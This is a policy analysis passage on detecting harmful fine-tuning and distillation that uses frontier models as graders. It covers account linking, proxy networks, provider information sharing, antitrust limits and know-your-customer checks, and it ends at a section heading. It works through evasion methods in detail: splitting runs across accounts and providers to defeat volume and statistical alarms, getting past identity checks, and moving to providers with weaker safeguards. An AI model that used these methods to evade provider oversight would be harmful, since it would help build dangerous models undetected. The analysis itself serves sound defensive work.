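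Cloud companies create a different gap, because businesses can access many frontier models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure rather than from the developer. CNAS explains that when a customer uses Claude through AWS's Bedrock service, the request goes to AWS, not Anthropic. AWS guarantees that it doesn't share customers' inputs and outputs with the models' developers. A customer could grade an entire training run this way, and Anthropic might see little or nothing of it.

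AWS would have the requests and could in principle group them and look for outliers as a developer would. CNAS gives several reasons to expect less of cloud companies. Their business doesn't depend on any particular model staying ahead, so they lose less when someone copies one. Their privacy commitments may limit how they can use the data even internally, and the teams responsible for security, misuse and sales may each have only some of the relevant information. Contracts between cloud companies and developers can also leave it unclear who should stop a campaign.

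These reasons concern distillation by competitors, but a cloud company might take a customer's attempt to build a dangerous model more seriously. It would still have to recognise the attempt, probably with less experience of how the model normally behaves. If the customer used the same model through OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS at once, each company would see only part of the run.

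## Linking requests spread across accounts and providers

A trainer who uses several accounts still sends the provider the same requests, but the records seem to belong to different customers. If the trainer splits the requests evenly among $k$ accounts, each account shows only $1/k$ of the volume.

Suppose a provider reviews any account that sends at least 10,000 similar requests. A small run that needs 24,000 scores would trigger a review if it used one or two accounts, but not if it split the requests evenly among three, because each would send only 8,000. Lowering the threshold to 2,000 would catch the run even if it were split evenly among twelve accounts. But far more legitimate customers send 2,000 similar requests than 10,000, and reviewers would have to check all of them.

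A rising average score survives splitting better than volume does. When the provider could compare all 1,000 questions in the small run, the test statistic $t$ was about 7.9, and values above 3 are rarely due to chance. In the best case for the provider, each question always comes back to the same account, so each account has $1{,}000/k$ questions to compare. Because $t$ grows with the square root of the number of questions,

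$$t_k \approx \frac{7.9}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With three accounts, $t$ is about 4.6 in each, and with six it is still 3.2. With 20 it falls to 1.8, which could easily be noise.

The provider doesn't have to find every account to recover the signal. If the run is spread across ten accounts and the provider correctly links five of them, it has 12,000 requests, which is enough to trigger the volume alarm and gives a $t$ of about 5.6.

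But a provider can't link requests that went to another company. If the trainer divides the run evenly among three providers, each receives 8,000 requests, too few to trigger the alarm even if the provider links all of its own accounts perfectly.

### What connects the accounts

Accounts run by the same people often share a payment method, an internet connection, a schedule or the wording of their requests. Anthropic attributed the campaigns it reported in February 2026 partly through matching IP addresses and request metadata. The metadata from the campaign attributed to Moonshot AI matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff, and the timing of the traffic attributed to MiniMax fitted that company's public product roadmap.

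One shared feature is rarely enough to link two accounts, because a large provider has so many pairs to compare. A provider with 500,000 accounts has about 125 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a particular feature, about 125,000 pairs will share it by coincidence. If the provider requires two independent features, each with that probability, the expected number of coincidental matches falls to about 0.1.

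The features used to link accounts are seldom independent. Employees of one company may share a payment card, an office network and a set of templates, and they start work at about the same time. Linking therefore shows which accounts probably belong to one organisation, but the provider still has to read the requests to judge whether the organisation is doing anything wrong.

Grading requests for a training run should be fairly easy to link across accounts by their timing. All the accounts serve the same training loop, so their bursts of requests should start together and pause together while the program updates the weights. No published study has tested this on grading traffic. The closest evidence is Anthropic's observation of synchronised accounts in the DeepSeek campaign.

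The wording of grading criteria could help a provider link accounts. If a trainer wrote the criteria, probably no other customer sends the same text. Once a reviewer has confirmed that one account is grading for harmful fine-tuning, the provider can search for other accounts that send the same criteria. This works less well when the criteria come from a popular evaluation tool or a public benchmark, because many unrelated customers send identical text.

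### How proxy networks mix customers together

A proxy network is a reseller's pool of accounts through which many hidden customers reach a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how these services, also known as "transfer stations", create thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. They also use stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use an account. A suspicious account may therefore belong to a legitimate company whose key was stolen.

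Proxy networks make detection harder by dividing one customer's requests among many accounts and by mixing many customers' requests in each account. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

The mixing defeats measures that treat an account as one customer. Suppose grading on one subject makes up 10% of an account's requests, and the other 90% fall evenly across 50 topics. The effective number of topics, which would be 1 if the account did nothing else, is then

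$$D = \frac{1}{0.1^2 + 50 \times 0.018^2} \approx 38$$

That account looks like it belongs to a general-purpose customer. To find the grading, the provider would have to group similar requests across all its accounts before looking at who sent them.

Some of the Chinese companies' methods would be of little use for grading. According to Anthropic, SenseTime's training data included other people's exchanges with Claude, bought from data vendors. Buying old exchanges gives a company answers to imitate without contacting the provider, but it doesn't help a trainer who needs scores for a changing model, because nobody has graded that model's new answers yet.

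Using a proxy network also creates a separate risk of discovery. Anthropic looks for signs that accounts belong to proxy networks, regardless of what the customers are doing. In the same report, it describes a network of fake dating apps that mostly used Claude through proxy accounts, and says that its general enforcement against account abuse often shuts down such accounts. A provider could interrupt a harmful training run this way without learning that the run existed.

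### How thinly real campaigns spread their requests

The campaigns that providers have reported vary widely in how many requests they sent per account. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's February and September reports. The last row comes from OpenAI's description of a July 2026 campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

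| Campaign | Period | Requests | Accounts or users | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | At least about 5,000 | At most about 30,000 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 10 days in June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax combined | Reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 |
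| Moonshot AI, relayed customer requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

The Alibaba figure is the least certain. The average is at most about 30,000 requests per account, and could be much lower, because Anthropic describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second pool, of unstated size, that Alibaba moved to when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic also reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Dividing the three-month total by 3,500 gives about 43,000 requests per account, but this leaves out the other accounts.

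On average, only Alibaba's accounts could have made enough requests to reach the hypothetical alarm of 10,000 per account. Anthropic and OpenAI still found the other campaigns, so they must have looked at more than volume per account.

The averages also describe very different activities. In the ten days shown in the table, Moonshot AI was forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model. Much of this traffic would have looked like ordinary use because ordinary people had written the questions. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot AI, so the average of 56 requests per account covers only part of the campaign.

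A harmful run would need far fewer accounts than these companies used. The small run would need 36 accounts at 670 requests each, or 6,000 accounts at four requests each. An individual could hardly obtain 6,000 accounts without a reseller.

### Why OpenAI caught a campaign with four requests per user

The July campaign is a useful test because its requests were so dispersed. The 16,000 requests are only those that matched the extraction pattern, and the same users may have sent others. Even so, two such requests per user per day would not trigger any reasonable volume alarm.

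The unusual requests probably exposed the campaign. OpenAI's software gives customers an encrypted copy of a model's reasoning, which they send back as a conversation continues. The operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it and write it out. Hardly any legitimate customer would do this, so a single request is strong evidence of attempted extraction.

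Suppose a provider handles 100 million ordinary requests a day, and one in 100 million happens to match such an unusual pattern. The July campaign averaged 8,000 matching requests a day at its peak, so all but one of the day's 8,001 matches would belong to it, whether they came from one user or 4,000.

Suppose that 1% of the ordinary requests are grading, and that a trainer requests all 24,000 scores for a small run in one day. The provider would find 1,024,000 grading requests, of which 2.3% belong to the run. If the run's requests come from thousands of accounts, nothing in their form distinguishes them from the other grading requests.

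A hazardous rubric falls in between. If one ordinary request in 100,000 contains similar material, mostly from safety researchers, the provider finds 1,000 innocent matches a day. A run that sends 1,200 such requests a day would account for 55% of all matches. Spreading a run therefore hides innocent-looking grading much better than it hides requests that are suspicious individually.

The Frontier Model Forum lists grading as a distillation method. In the version it describes, someone asks the grader to explain its complete evaluation method, including its criteria, how it finds errors and how it weighs different factors, and then trains another model on the explanation. This should be easier to notice than a request for a score, but a trainer who only needs a reward can ask for just the score. The Forum also warns that every method on its list has benign uses, which makes detection difficult.

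OpenAI's investigation also shows how finding one pattern can lead to others. According to The Tribune, OpenAI looked further and found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users. CyberScoop describes the same figure as growth in the number of suspicious users, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from better linking. A provider that found one account with an unusual rubric could likewise look for related prompts from other accounts.

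The campaign still wasn't caught immediately. It began in early July, and OpenAI says it had fully disrupted it by 28 July, three days after the peak. It is also unclear whether one group was responsible, because OpenAI attributes only a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't specify how many of the users were linked to Moonshot.

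Campaigns of this size are apparently routine. In November 2026, the Spanish newspaper article *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (OKDIARIO) reported that OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. This suggests that OpenAI can link accounts on a large scale, but the figure doesn't show how many campaigns OpenAI misses or how many of the accounts belong to innocent customers.

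### Grading in the campaigns of 2026

In its September report, Anthropic mentions grading in two of the campaigns. Xiaomi used Claude to judge the quality of certain answers, as part of a larger effort to prepare training data. Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China) used Claude to judge model outputs and to score and filter training data.

A later Zhipu campaign concerned hacking, which makes it closer to harmful fine-tuning than DeepSeek's rubric grading was. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu built capture-the-flag challenges from public records of software vulnerabilities. It then used another American company's top model to solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's responses.

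Neither company would have seen the whole operation in its own traffic. One company's model wrote solutions to hacking challenges, and Anthropic's models judged them. Zhipu had first tried Anthropic's Fable model, but its stronger cyber safeguards degraded the results. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees switched to the other two models specifically because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Strong safeguards at one provider may therefore lead people to move this kind of work to another provider, or to an older model from the same provider.

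The case still differs from grading that directly supplies a harmful reward. Claude was judging answers from another frontier model, not from the model in training, probably so that Zhipu could choose which ones to train on. Anthropic doesn't claim that Zhipu meant to attack anyone, and cyber skill has many defensive uses. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the requests were for grading or how it recognised them.

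Splitting the work between two companies' models created an unusual opportunity to link the requests. The other company had a record of the solutions its model had written, and Anthropic then received the same text for grading. By comparing records, the two companies could have used identical passages to connect the two halves of the work. Usually, the trained model writes its answers on the trainer's own machines, so no other provider has a copy to compare.

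### What the US agencies found

The broadest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies conclude that Chinese companies deliberately spread their operations across providers, platforms and pathways to avoid detection at any single point.

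They say requests go directly to a provider's API or through cloud companies, proxy networks and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one connection. Aggregators automatically obscure information about the user. The companies sending the requests also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If a provider blocks one pathway, automated systems move the requests to another.

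To detect distillation, the agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud companies and aggregators. Their remaining advice, to alter the responses that suspected distillers receive, applies after detection. The recommended signs are suited to detecting large campaigns, but a small grading run could fit within normal limits. A legitimate company that starts using a new model for evaluation may well use its full allowance on the first day.

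Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out the following month. The agencies date R1's release to early 2025, so neither model could have helped train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong dates, but they don't say so.

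The list for Moonshot AI has a different problem. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, so Moonshot AI would not have needed covert access to learn from it.

These mistakes are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models were used to train which others. They matter less for its account of the pathways, which fits what the companies have reported. Anthropic found proxy networks that spread traffic across its own API and cloud platforms. According to the news site TechInformed, OpenAI told Congress in February that requests had gone through third-party services to hide their origin. But the agencies may have learned much of this from the same companies, so the agreement can't be treated as independent confirmation.

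The findings apply only partly to harmful fine-tuning. The individual and the small group described earlier do not need an operation of this size, but they might still use an aggregator for convenience. The provider would then lose much of the information that could link their requests, even if they were not trying to hide.

### Sharing indicators between providers

If several providers each hold part of a run, they can reassemble it only by sharing information. They may not need to exchange customers' text, though. CNAS has suggested sharing account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two providers can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same text without showing it to each other.

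Each grading request contains a new answer, so hashes of whole requests would almost never match. The providers would have to hash the criteria or the question separately. Even then, changing one character produces a completely different hash, so exact matching works only if the trainer uses the same wording everywhere.

Providers share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, information about threats, such as suspected actors and technical indicators, and dangerous capabilities, including those related to biological weapons and cyberattacks.

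It is unclear which of the agreement's categories covers grading for harmful fine-tuning. The agreement defines threats in terms of unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them, but a trainer may be an ordinary paying customer who asks for scores. If the trained model is meant to help with weapons or cyberattacks, the category for dangerous capabilities seems a better fit. A fine-tuning run that only removes refusals may fit neither category.

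Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts. OpenAI passed its findings about the July campaign to the Forum and to government channels. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI also worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts whose traffic went through their services.

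Competition law limits how far this cooperation can go. Agreements between competitors are suspect under US law, and a company can face expensive litigation even if its cooperation turns out to be legal. Just Security's August 2026 article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. He said members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

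Lawyers disagree about how much of this caution is necessary. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, writes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts the exchange of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. He sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers relevant work between AI companies, but thinks the question is uncertain enough that Congress should add an explicit exemption. General guidelines on cooperation between competitors might have helped, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew them in December 2024.

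Antitrust officials are more relaxed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October 2026, reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division thinks existing law allows some coordination on safety, and has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it might protect large companies from competition.

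The officials' argument is stronger for technical indicators. In 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust shouldn't prevent companies from sharing cyber threat information, and a hashed rubric or a proxy server's address is similar. Customer information is more sensitive because competitors could use it commercially, but providers often need it to establish that two accounts at different companies belong to the same person.

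A bill introduced in Congress in July would settle some of this. According to an article in Just Security, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect cooperation on six kinds of risk, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security, and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons, whoever provides it. Sharing information about a small group training a model for biological weapons should therefore qualify even if the group is American. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address such risks. People who helped develop the proposal wrote the article, so they aren't neutral about the need for it.

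Even if the law changed, sharing information between providers would have practical limits. According to the same article, SpaceXAI and smaller developers are outside the Forum, and a trainer can use their models too. Indicators also go out of date when a network replaces its accounts. Finally, a provider has to suspect a grading run before it can share anything about it. If three providers each see 8,000 unremarkable requests, none of them has a reason to contact the others.

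### How much disagreement between graders costs the trainer

Spreading a run across different models adds noise to the reward, because the graders won't always agree. The scores then depend partly on which model judged each answer.

Studies of judges suggest roughly how often strong graders disagree. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the strong grader disagreed with the panel of frontier models on about 8% of criteria. Peng and colleagues' results for coding sessions allow a rougher estimate for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. If their balanced accuracies are treated as ordinary accuracy rates and their mistakes are assumed to be independent, the two models would disagree on about 23% of criteria. They would disagree less if they tend to make the same mistakes, as *Jev-as-a-Reward* found safety judges do.

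For pass-or-fail criteria, the cost of mixing them is easy to estimate. If each request goes to either model at random, their error rates average out, and so does the factor $J$ by which errors shrink the training signal:

$$J_{\text{mix}} = \frac{0.79 + 0.69}{2} = 0.74$$

That is about 6% below GPT-5.4 alone, so the trainer would need roughly 7% more training steps.

Numerical scores cause a further problem because some graders are stricter than others. In the earlier example, four answers scored 2, 5, 7 and 6, giving advantages of −3, 0, +2 and +1. If a grader two points stricter had judged the last two answers, the scores would be 2, 5, 5 and 4, with a mean of 4, and the advantages would be −2, +1, +1 and 0. The training program would then reward the second and third answers equally, although the third was clearly better.

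If the two graders differ by $\delta$ points and each judges a random half of the answers, the difference adds $\delta^2/4$ to the variance of the scores. A two-point difference adds 1, compared with a variance of 3.5 in the original four scores. The added noise is noticeable, but it doesn't consistently favour bad answers, and the trained model can't exploit it.

Graders can also reward different qualities. Liu and colleagues' model wrote longer answers after training with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the grader than with GPT-4o-mini. Mixing such graders would train the model towards a compromise between them, which could give worse results than using the better grader alone. It could also give better results, because an answer that gets an undeserved high score from one grader may not get one from another.

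Disagreement between graders is unlikely to deter a trainer from spreading a run across accounts and providers. Often there would be no disagreement, because accounts that use the same model share the same grader, even if the trainer reaches it through several cloud companies.

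## Checking who the customer is and what the grading is for

Splitting a run among many accounts is easy when anyone with an email address and a payment card can open one. It gets harder if each account needs a real person or company behind it. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are duties or policies to establish who a customer is, and sometimes what they are using the service for, before or during access.

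Banks have worked under such rules for decades. Most countries' versions follow Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Moody's *KYC in context* summarises the recommendation as requiring banks to identify and verify each customer, find the "beneficial owners" who ultimately own or control the customer, and keep monitoring the relationship, with closer checks where the risk is higher. Banks also have to understand what the customer wants the account for. A model provider could follow the same sequence.

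| Step | In a bank | For a customer who uses a model as a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Check a passport or company registration | The same |
| Establish who controls the account | Find the people who own the company | Find out whether the customer passes access on to someone else |
| Ask the purpose | Ask what the account is for | Ask whether the scores will train a model, and which one |
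| Watch whether use matches the purpose | Compare payments with the stated business | Compare the questions, criteria and scores with the stated purpose |

Knowing who a customer is reveals little about their purpose, and vice versa. A chemist with a genuine passport and a real university post can still train a harmful model. *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes broad KYC rules for AI, gives the example of two people who send a model the same prompt to map a network's exposed services. One is testing the defences of a rural hospital system and the other belongs to a ransomware crew. If the provider asks what they are doing, both will say they are testing defences.

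Identity checks still help with split runs because they make each extra account more expensive. A small run spread as thinly as the campaigns Anthropic reported in February would need 36 accounts. If each account required a different verified person and a borrowed identity cost $50 (an assumed price), the identities would cost $1,800, more than ten times the $168 for the grading. But a trainer who keeps the whole run in one account needs only one identity and can use their own.

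### What OpenAI and Anthropic check now

OpenAI introduced organisation verification for its API in April 2025. According to Singh's *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, the company presented it as a way for developers to unlock its most advanced models and as a measure against unsafe use. The requirement depended on the model, not on the customer's level of usage. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, shows that even customers in the highest spending tier had to verify before using the reasoning model o3.

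Sometimes verification was required only for a particular feature. In 2025, developers reported that unverified organisations could use GPT-5 but could not stream its replies (receive them piece by piece as the model writes). Someone who wants a one-digit score doesn't need streaming, so this restriction would hardly have affected grading.

OpenAI now describes two kinds of check in *API Organization Verification*. For business verification, a company supplies its registered name, address and official documents, along with accurate information about its activities or "intended use of OpenAI". OpenAI may compare these with business or tax records and screen the company for risk. For identity verification, a person photographs an original government ID and may have to take a selfie.

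Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and this rule does the most to hinder splitting a run across accounts. But a customer who fails verification keeps their existing access. If that includes an older model, they can still use it as a grader, and it is good enough for training that only removes refusals.

Anthropic's checks are similar but apply to what it calls "a few use cases". According to *Identity verification on Claude*, customers may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine platform checks. An outside company, Persona, collects the ID and selfie, and organisations also give their registration number. Anthropic says it uses this data only to confirm who the customer is, so it would have to ask separately what the grading is for.

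In February 2026 Anthropic also said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It didn't describe the new checks. The checks on security research programmes matter most for hazardous grading, because a customer who says they do security research has a plausible reason to score attack code.

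Neither company describes a check triggered by bulk grading. A customer with access to a suitable model can apparently go from ten grading requests a day to ten thousand without answering any new questions about who they are, although usage monitoring may detect the change.

### Approved access for biology and cybersecurity

Providers ask about purpose when a customer wants fewer safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI announced a programme that gives vetted institutions a less restricted version of its models for research in biodefence and the life sciences. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, from February 2026, lets people who do defensive security work verify themselves so they run into safeguards less often. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a model with strong hacking skills so they can find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic has since announced that it is extending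 the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

These programmes control access to a stronger or more permissive model, but they don't control grading itself. A customer without approval can still ask the ordinary model to grade hazardous answers, though its safeguards may block the request. Approved customers may get a grader that is more willing to judge hazardous work and better at it. A small group that lacked the expertise to judge its own model's answers would gain a great deal from getting approved dishonestly, so the provider has to vet applicants to these programmes more carefully than ordinary API customers.

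The programmes could also make harmful grading outside them easier to find. In the earlier example, a harmful run sent 1,200 of a day's 2,200 requests with hazardous rubrics. If 80% of the innocent requests came from approved accounts, the provider could set those aside, and the harmful run would make up 86% of the remaining requests, compared with 55% of the original total. This works only if most researchers can get approval without much trouble.

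Even Cato calls know-your-customer (KYC) checks sensible when a laboratory gives a small set of partners early access to its most capable systems.

### What US law requires

American legislators and officials have proposed several relevant measures, but none of the main ones would clearly require a company that sells access to a model to find out how its customers intend to use it.

| Measure | Status | Covers | Checks on customers |
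|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's cloud rule | Proposed in January 2024, not enacted | Computing power | Identity of foreign customers |
| White House memo on distillation | Issued in April 2026, not binding | Model access by foreign distillers | None |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Through a House committee in April 2026 | Model access by foreign distillers | None directly, but sanctions would require screening |
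| GUARD Act | Through a Senate committee in spring 2026 | Chatbots, broadly defined | Age |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Developers of frontier models | None among the reported duties |

The Commerce Department's proposal is the closest to banking rules. It would apply to American companies that rent out servers, storage and networking, and to their foreign resellers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), these companies would have to run a customer identification programme for foreign customers and report transactions that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with potential for malicious use. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

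Even if the rule took effect, it would mostly cover the machines on which someone trains a model, not the API that supplies the scores. A foreign trainer who rented American servers would have to identify themselves to the cloud company, but fine-tuning a small model might not count as training a large one. The rule would not apply to American trainers or to anyone who owned their hardware.

The White House memo does concern access to models. The Office of Science and Technology Policy sent it to the heads of federal departments on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. In it, the Office accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of using proxy accounts to distill American models on an industrial scale. The administration promises to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop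 best practices with them and consider ways to hold foreign actors accountable. According to The Next Web, the memo is a policy statement, not an executive order or a binding regulation. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS calls on the government to add specific ways to hold distillers accountable and to deal with their access to advanced chips.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act could indirectly lead to customer checks. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the government would have to identify, within 180 days, which entities had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied their fraudulent accounts. It could then list them publicly and impose sanctions. Providers would need to screen customers against the sanctioned companies, which the article describes as a meaningful burden for cloud providers and API intermediaries. Screening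 might catch a Chinese laboratory that used its own name or a known affiliate's, but it would not catch an unknown individual or small group.

The GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved by 22 votes to 0, would require far more people to identify themselves. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?*, the bill's definition of a chatbot includes almost any AI system that responds to open-ended questions. Users would have to upload a government ID, scan their face or link financial records. But the bill is meant to protect children, so these checks are for age, and any adult who wanted to train a harmful model would pass them.

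Other bills would regulate the companies that build frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would require those companies to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, mentions no duty to check customers. In September, the Act's sponsor was hoping for a committee hearing in November.

Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November but that their AI policy is still unclear, and suggests that the states may move faster.

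*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lifted them around the end of June. Export controls depend on where a product goes and who receives it, so a company subject to them has to know something about its customers. But export controls don't normally distinguish between domestic customers with different intentions.

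For now, American providers mostly choose their own checks. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends stronger verification of account identities, but following it is voluntary (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026).

### How customers get past identity checks

A reseller can pass every check honestly without revealing who is training the model, because the provider verifies the reseller's company and the trainer is one of the reseller's customers. The provider is like a bank that knows the account holder but not the beneficial owner.

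OpenAI has begun to address this through new usage policies. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that, from 20 November 2026, services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models, such as model routers and AI gateways, must first get its permission. Fraudulent proxy networks are unlikely to apply. For services that do, OpenAI could make permission depend on whether they check their own customers, although the article doesn't mention such a condition.

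The requirement also exempts applications that merely build a model into a function of their own. This exemption is reasonable for a travel app, but it would probably also cover a company that sells automated evaluation. That company's customers could send it answers and receive scores from an OpenAI model without OpenAI knowing who the customers were. Only the evaluation company could then carry out the later steps of KYC.

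False identities are a simpler problem, and the document checks should stop many of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject photocopies and screenshots of IDs, and a selfie makes it harder to use a stolen passport. These checks don't stop a real person from lending their identity to someone else. A stolen API key also bypasses them, because the provider verified only the key's owner.

Customers can also stay below the threshold that triggers a check. No practical threshold would catch someone who needs only 500 labelled answers for a local grader. A small group that needs 24,000 judgments on specialised material would find it harder to stay below the threshold, especially if it could verify only a few accounts.

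Finally, a trainer can go to a provider in a country without the rule. This is realistic because the best Chinese graders nearly match the American ones. A strict American rule could push both harmful trainers and honest researchers towards Chinese services or open-weight models, where American providers would not see their grading requests.

### What KYC has achieved in banking

Banks offer the longest record of what such rules catch and cost. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must report every cash transaction above $10,000, with the customer's name, address and identification number, even if it has known the customer for decades. Cato cites figures for a single year in which compliance cost $59 billion and banks filed 28 million reports on their customers, which led to 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service.

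That is about one IRS investigation for every 102,000 reports. The comparison makes the system look worse than it is, because other agencies also use the reports and investigators consult them in cases that began elsewhere. The rules may also deter criminals from using banks, which a count of investigations wouldn't measure. Cato campaigns against financial surveillance and chose the figures to make its case.

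In 1994 Congress told the Treasury to cut the number of cash reports by at least 30%. In 2001 it found that their volume was again interfering with law enforcement, and in 2020 it ordered a review of the $10,000 threshold. The problem is that everything above a fixed amount must be reported, though nearly all of it is legal. Requiring providers to report every customer above 10,000 grading requests would have the same problem, because most of those customers would be testing their own products.

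With a fixed threshold, people also know how much they can do without anyone questioning them. Bank customers who want to avoid a report split their cash into smaller deposits, which is called structuring. Congress made structuring a crime in itself, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the money came from drugs or fraud. Someone could similarly split a grading run among accounts or providers, which Cato argues is cheaper than structuring and much harder to spot.

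A criminal whom one bank turns away may face the same questions at the next, because a person can't easily keep and move large sums without using a regulated institution. Model providers lack this advantage, because someone who can't get a frontier grader can download a slightly worse one.

### Privacy, independent researchers and lost business

Many customers dislike giving identity documents to an AI company. When OpenAI introduced its checks, the developer who started the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* objected that customers' biometric data could be sold if a verification partner went bankrupt, or stolen by hackers. Anthropic says that Persona holds the IDs and selfies, that Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems, and that neither company may use them for advertising. This reduces the number of copies, but customers still have to trust Persona.

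Records of what customers use a model for can be more sensitive than a passport photo. Cato warns that descriptions of customers' security work could reveal their product plans or their clients' unpatched weaknesses, and that storing these descriptions together would give a thief a list of targets. A list of everyone who grades hazardous biology would be just as attractive to a thief. Providers could reduce the risk by asking few customers and deleting most answers soon afterwards, but they couldn't later check whether a customer had kept to a deleted declaration.

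These checks may hurt independent researchers most. Their grading already looks suspicious, and they may have no company to register and no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI doesn't accept student IDs, requires documents from a supported country, and says nobody can manually override a result. In the thread about o3, a customer whose organisation was older than ChatGPT described failing business verification with no way to retry. Another user advised finding a different ID or waiting 90 days.

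A provider could reduce this harm by giving individuals a way to qualify, such as a reference from an established researcher or a link to published work, and by having a person decide appeals. Anthropic already offers a form for customers whose verification fails. Researchers who still can't get access could often use an open-weight grader, but so could the people the check is meant to stop, which makes the check less useful.

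It is uncertain how much business a provider would lose by checking customers' identities. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic has turned away significant revenue, and trillions of tokens of traffic, from malicious networks. Those losses came from its defences against distillation generally, so they don't isolate the effect of identity checks. Still, they show that a provider will give up a lot of business when the customer is helping a competitor.

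Harmful grading brings in little money, so refusing it costs a provider almost nothing directly. The expense comes from checking everyone else. If staff spent two hours confirming one customer's purpose, at an assumed $60 an hour, that would cost $120, most of the $168 a customer pays for a small run. Cato also argues that KYC burdens start-ups more than large companies. A provider therefore has good reason to ask detailed questions only when the subject is dangerous.

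### A purpose declaration for hazardous grading

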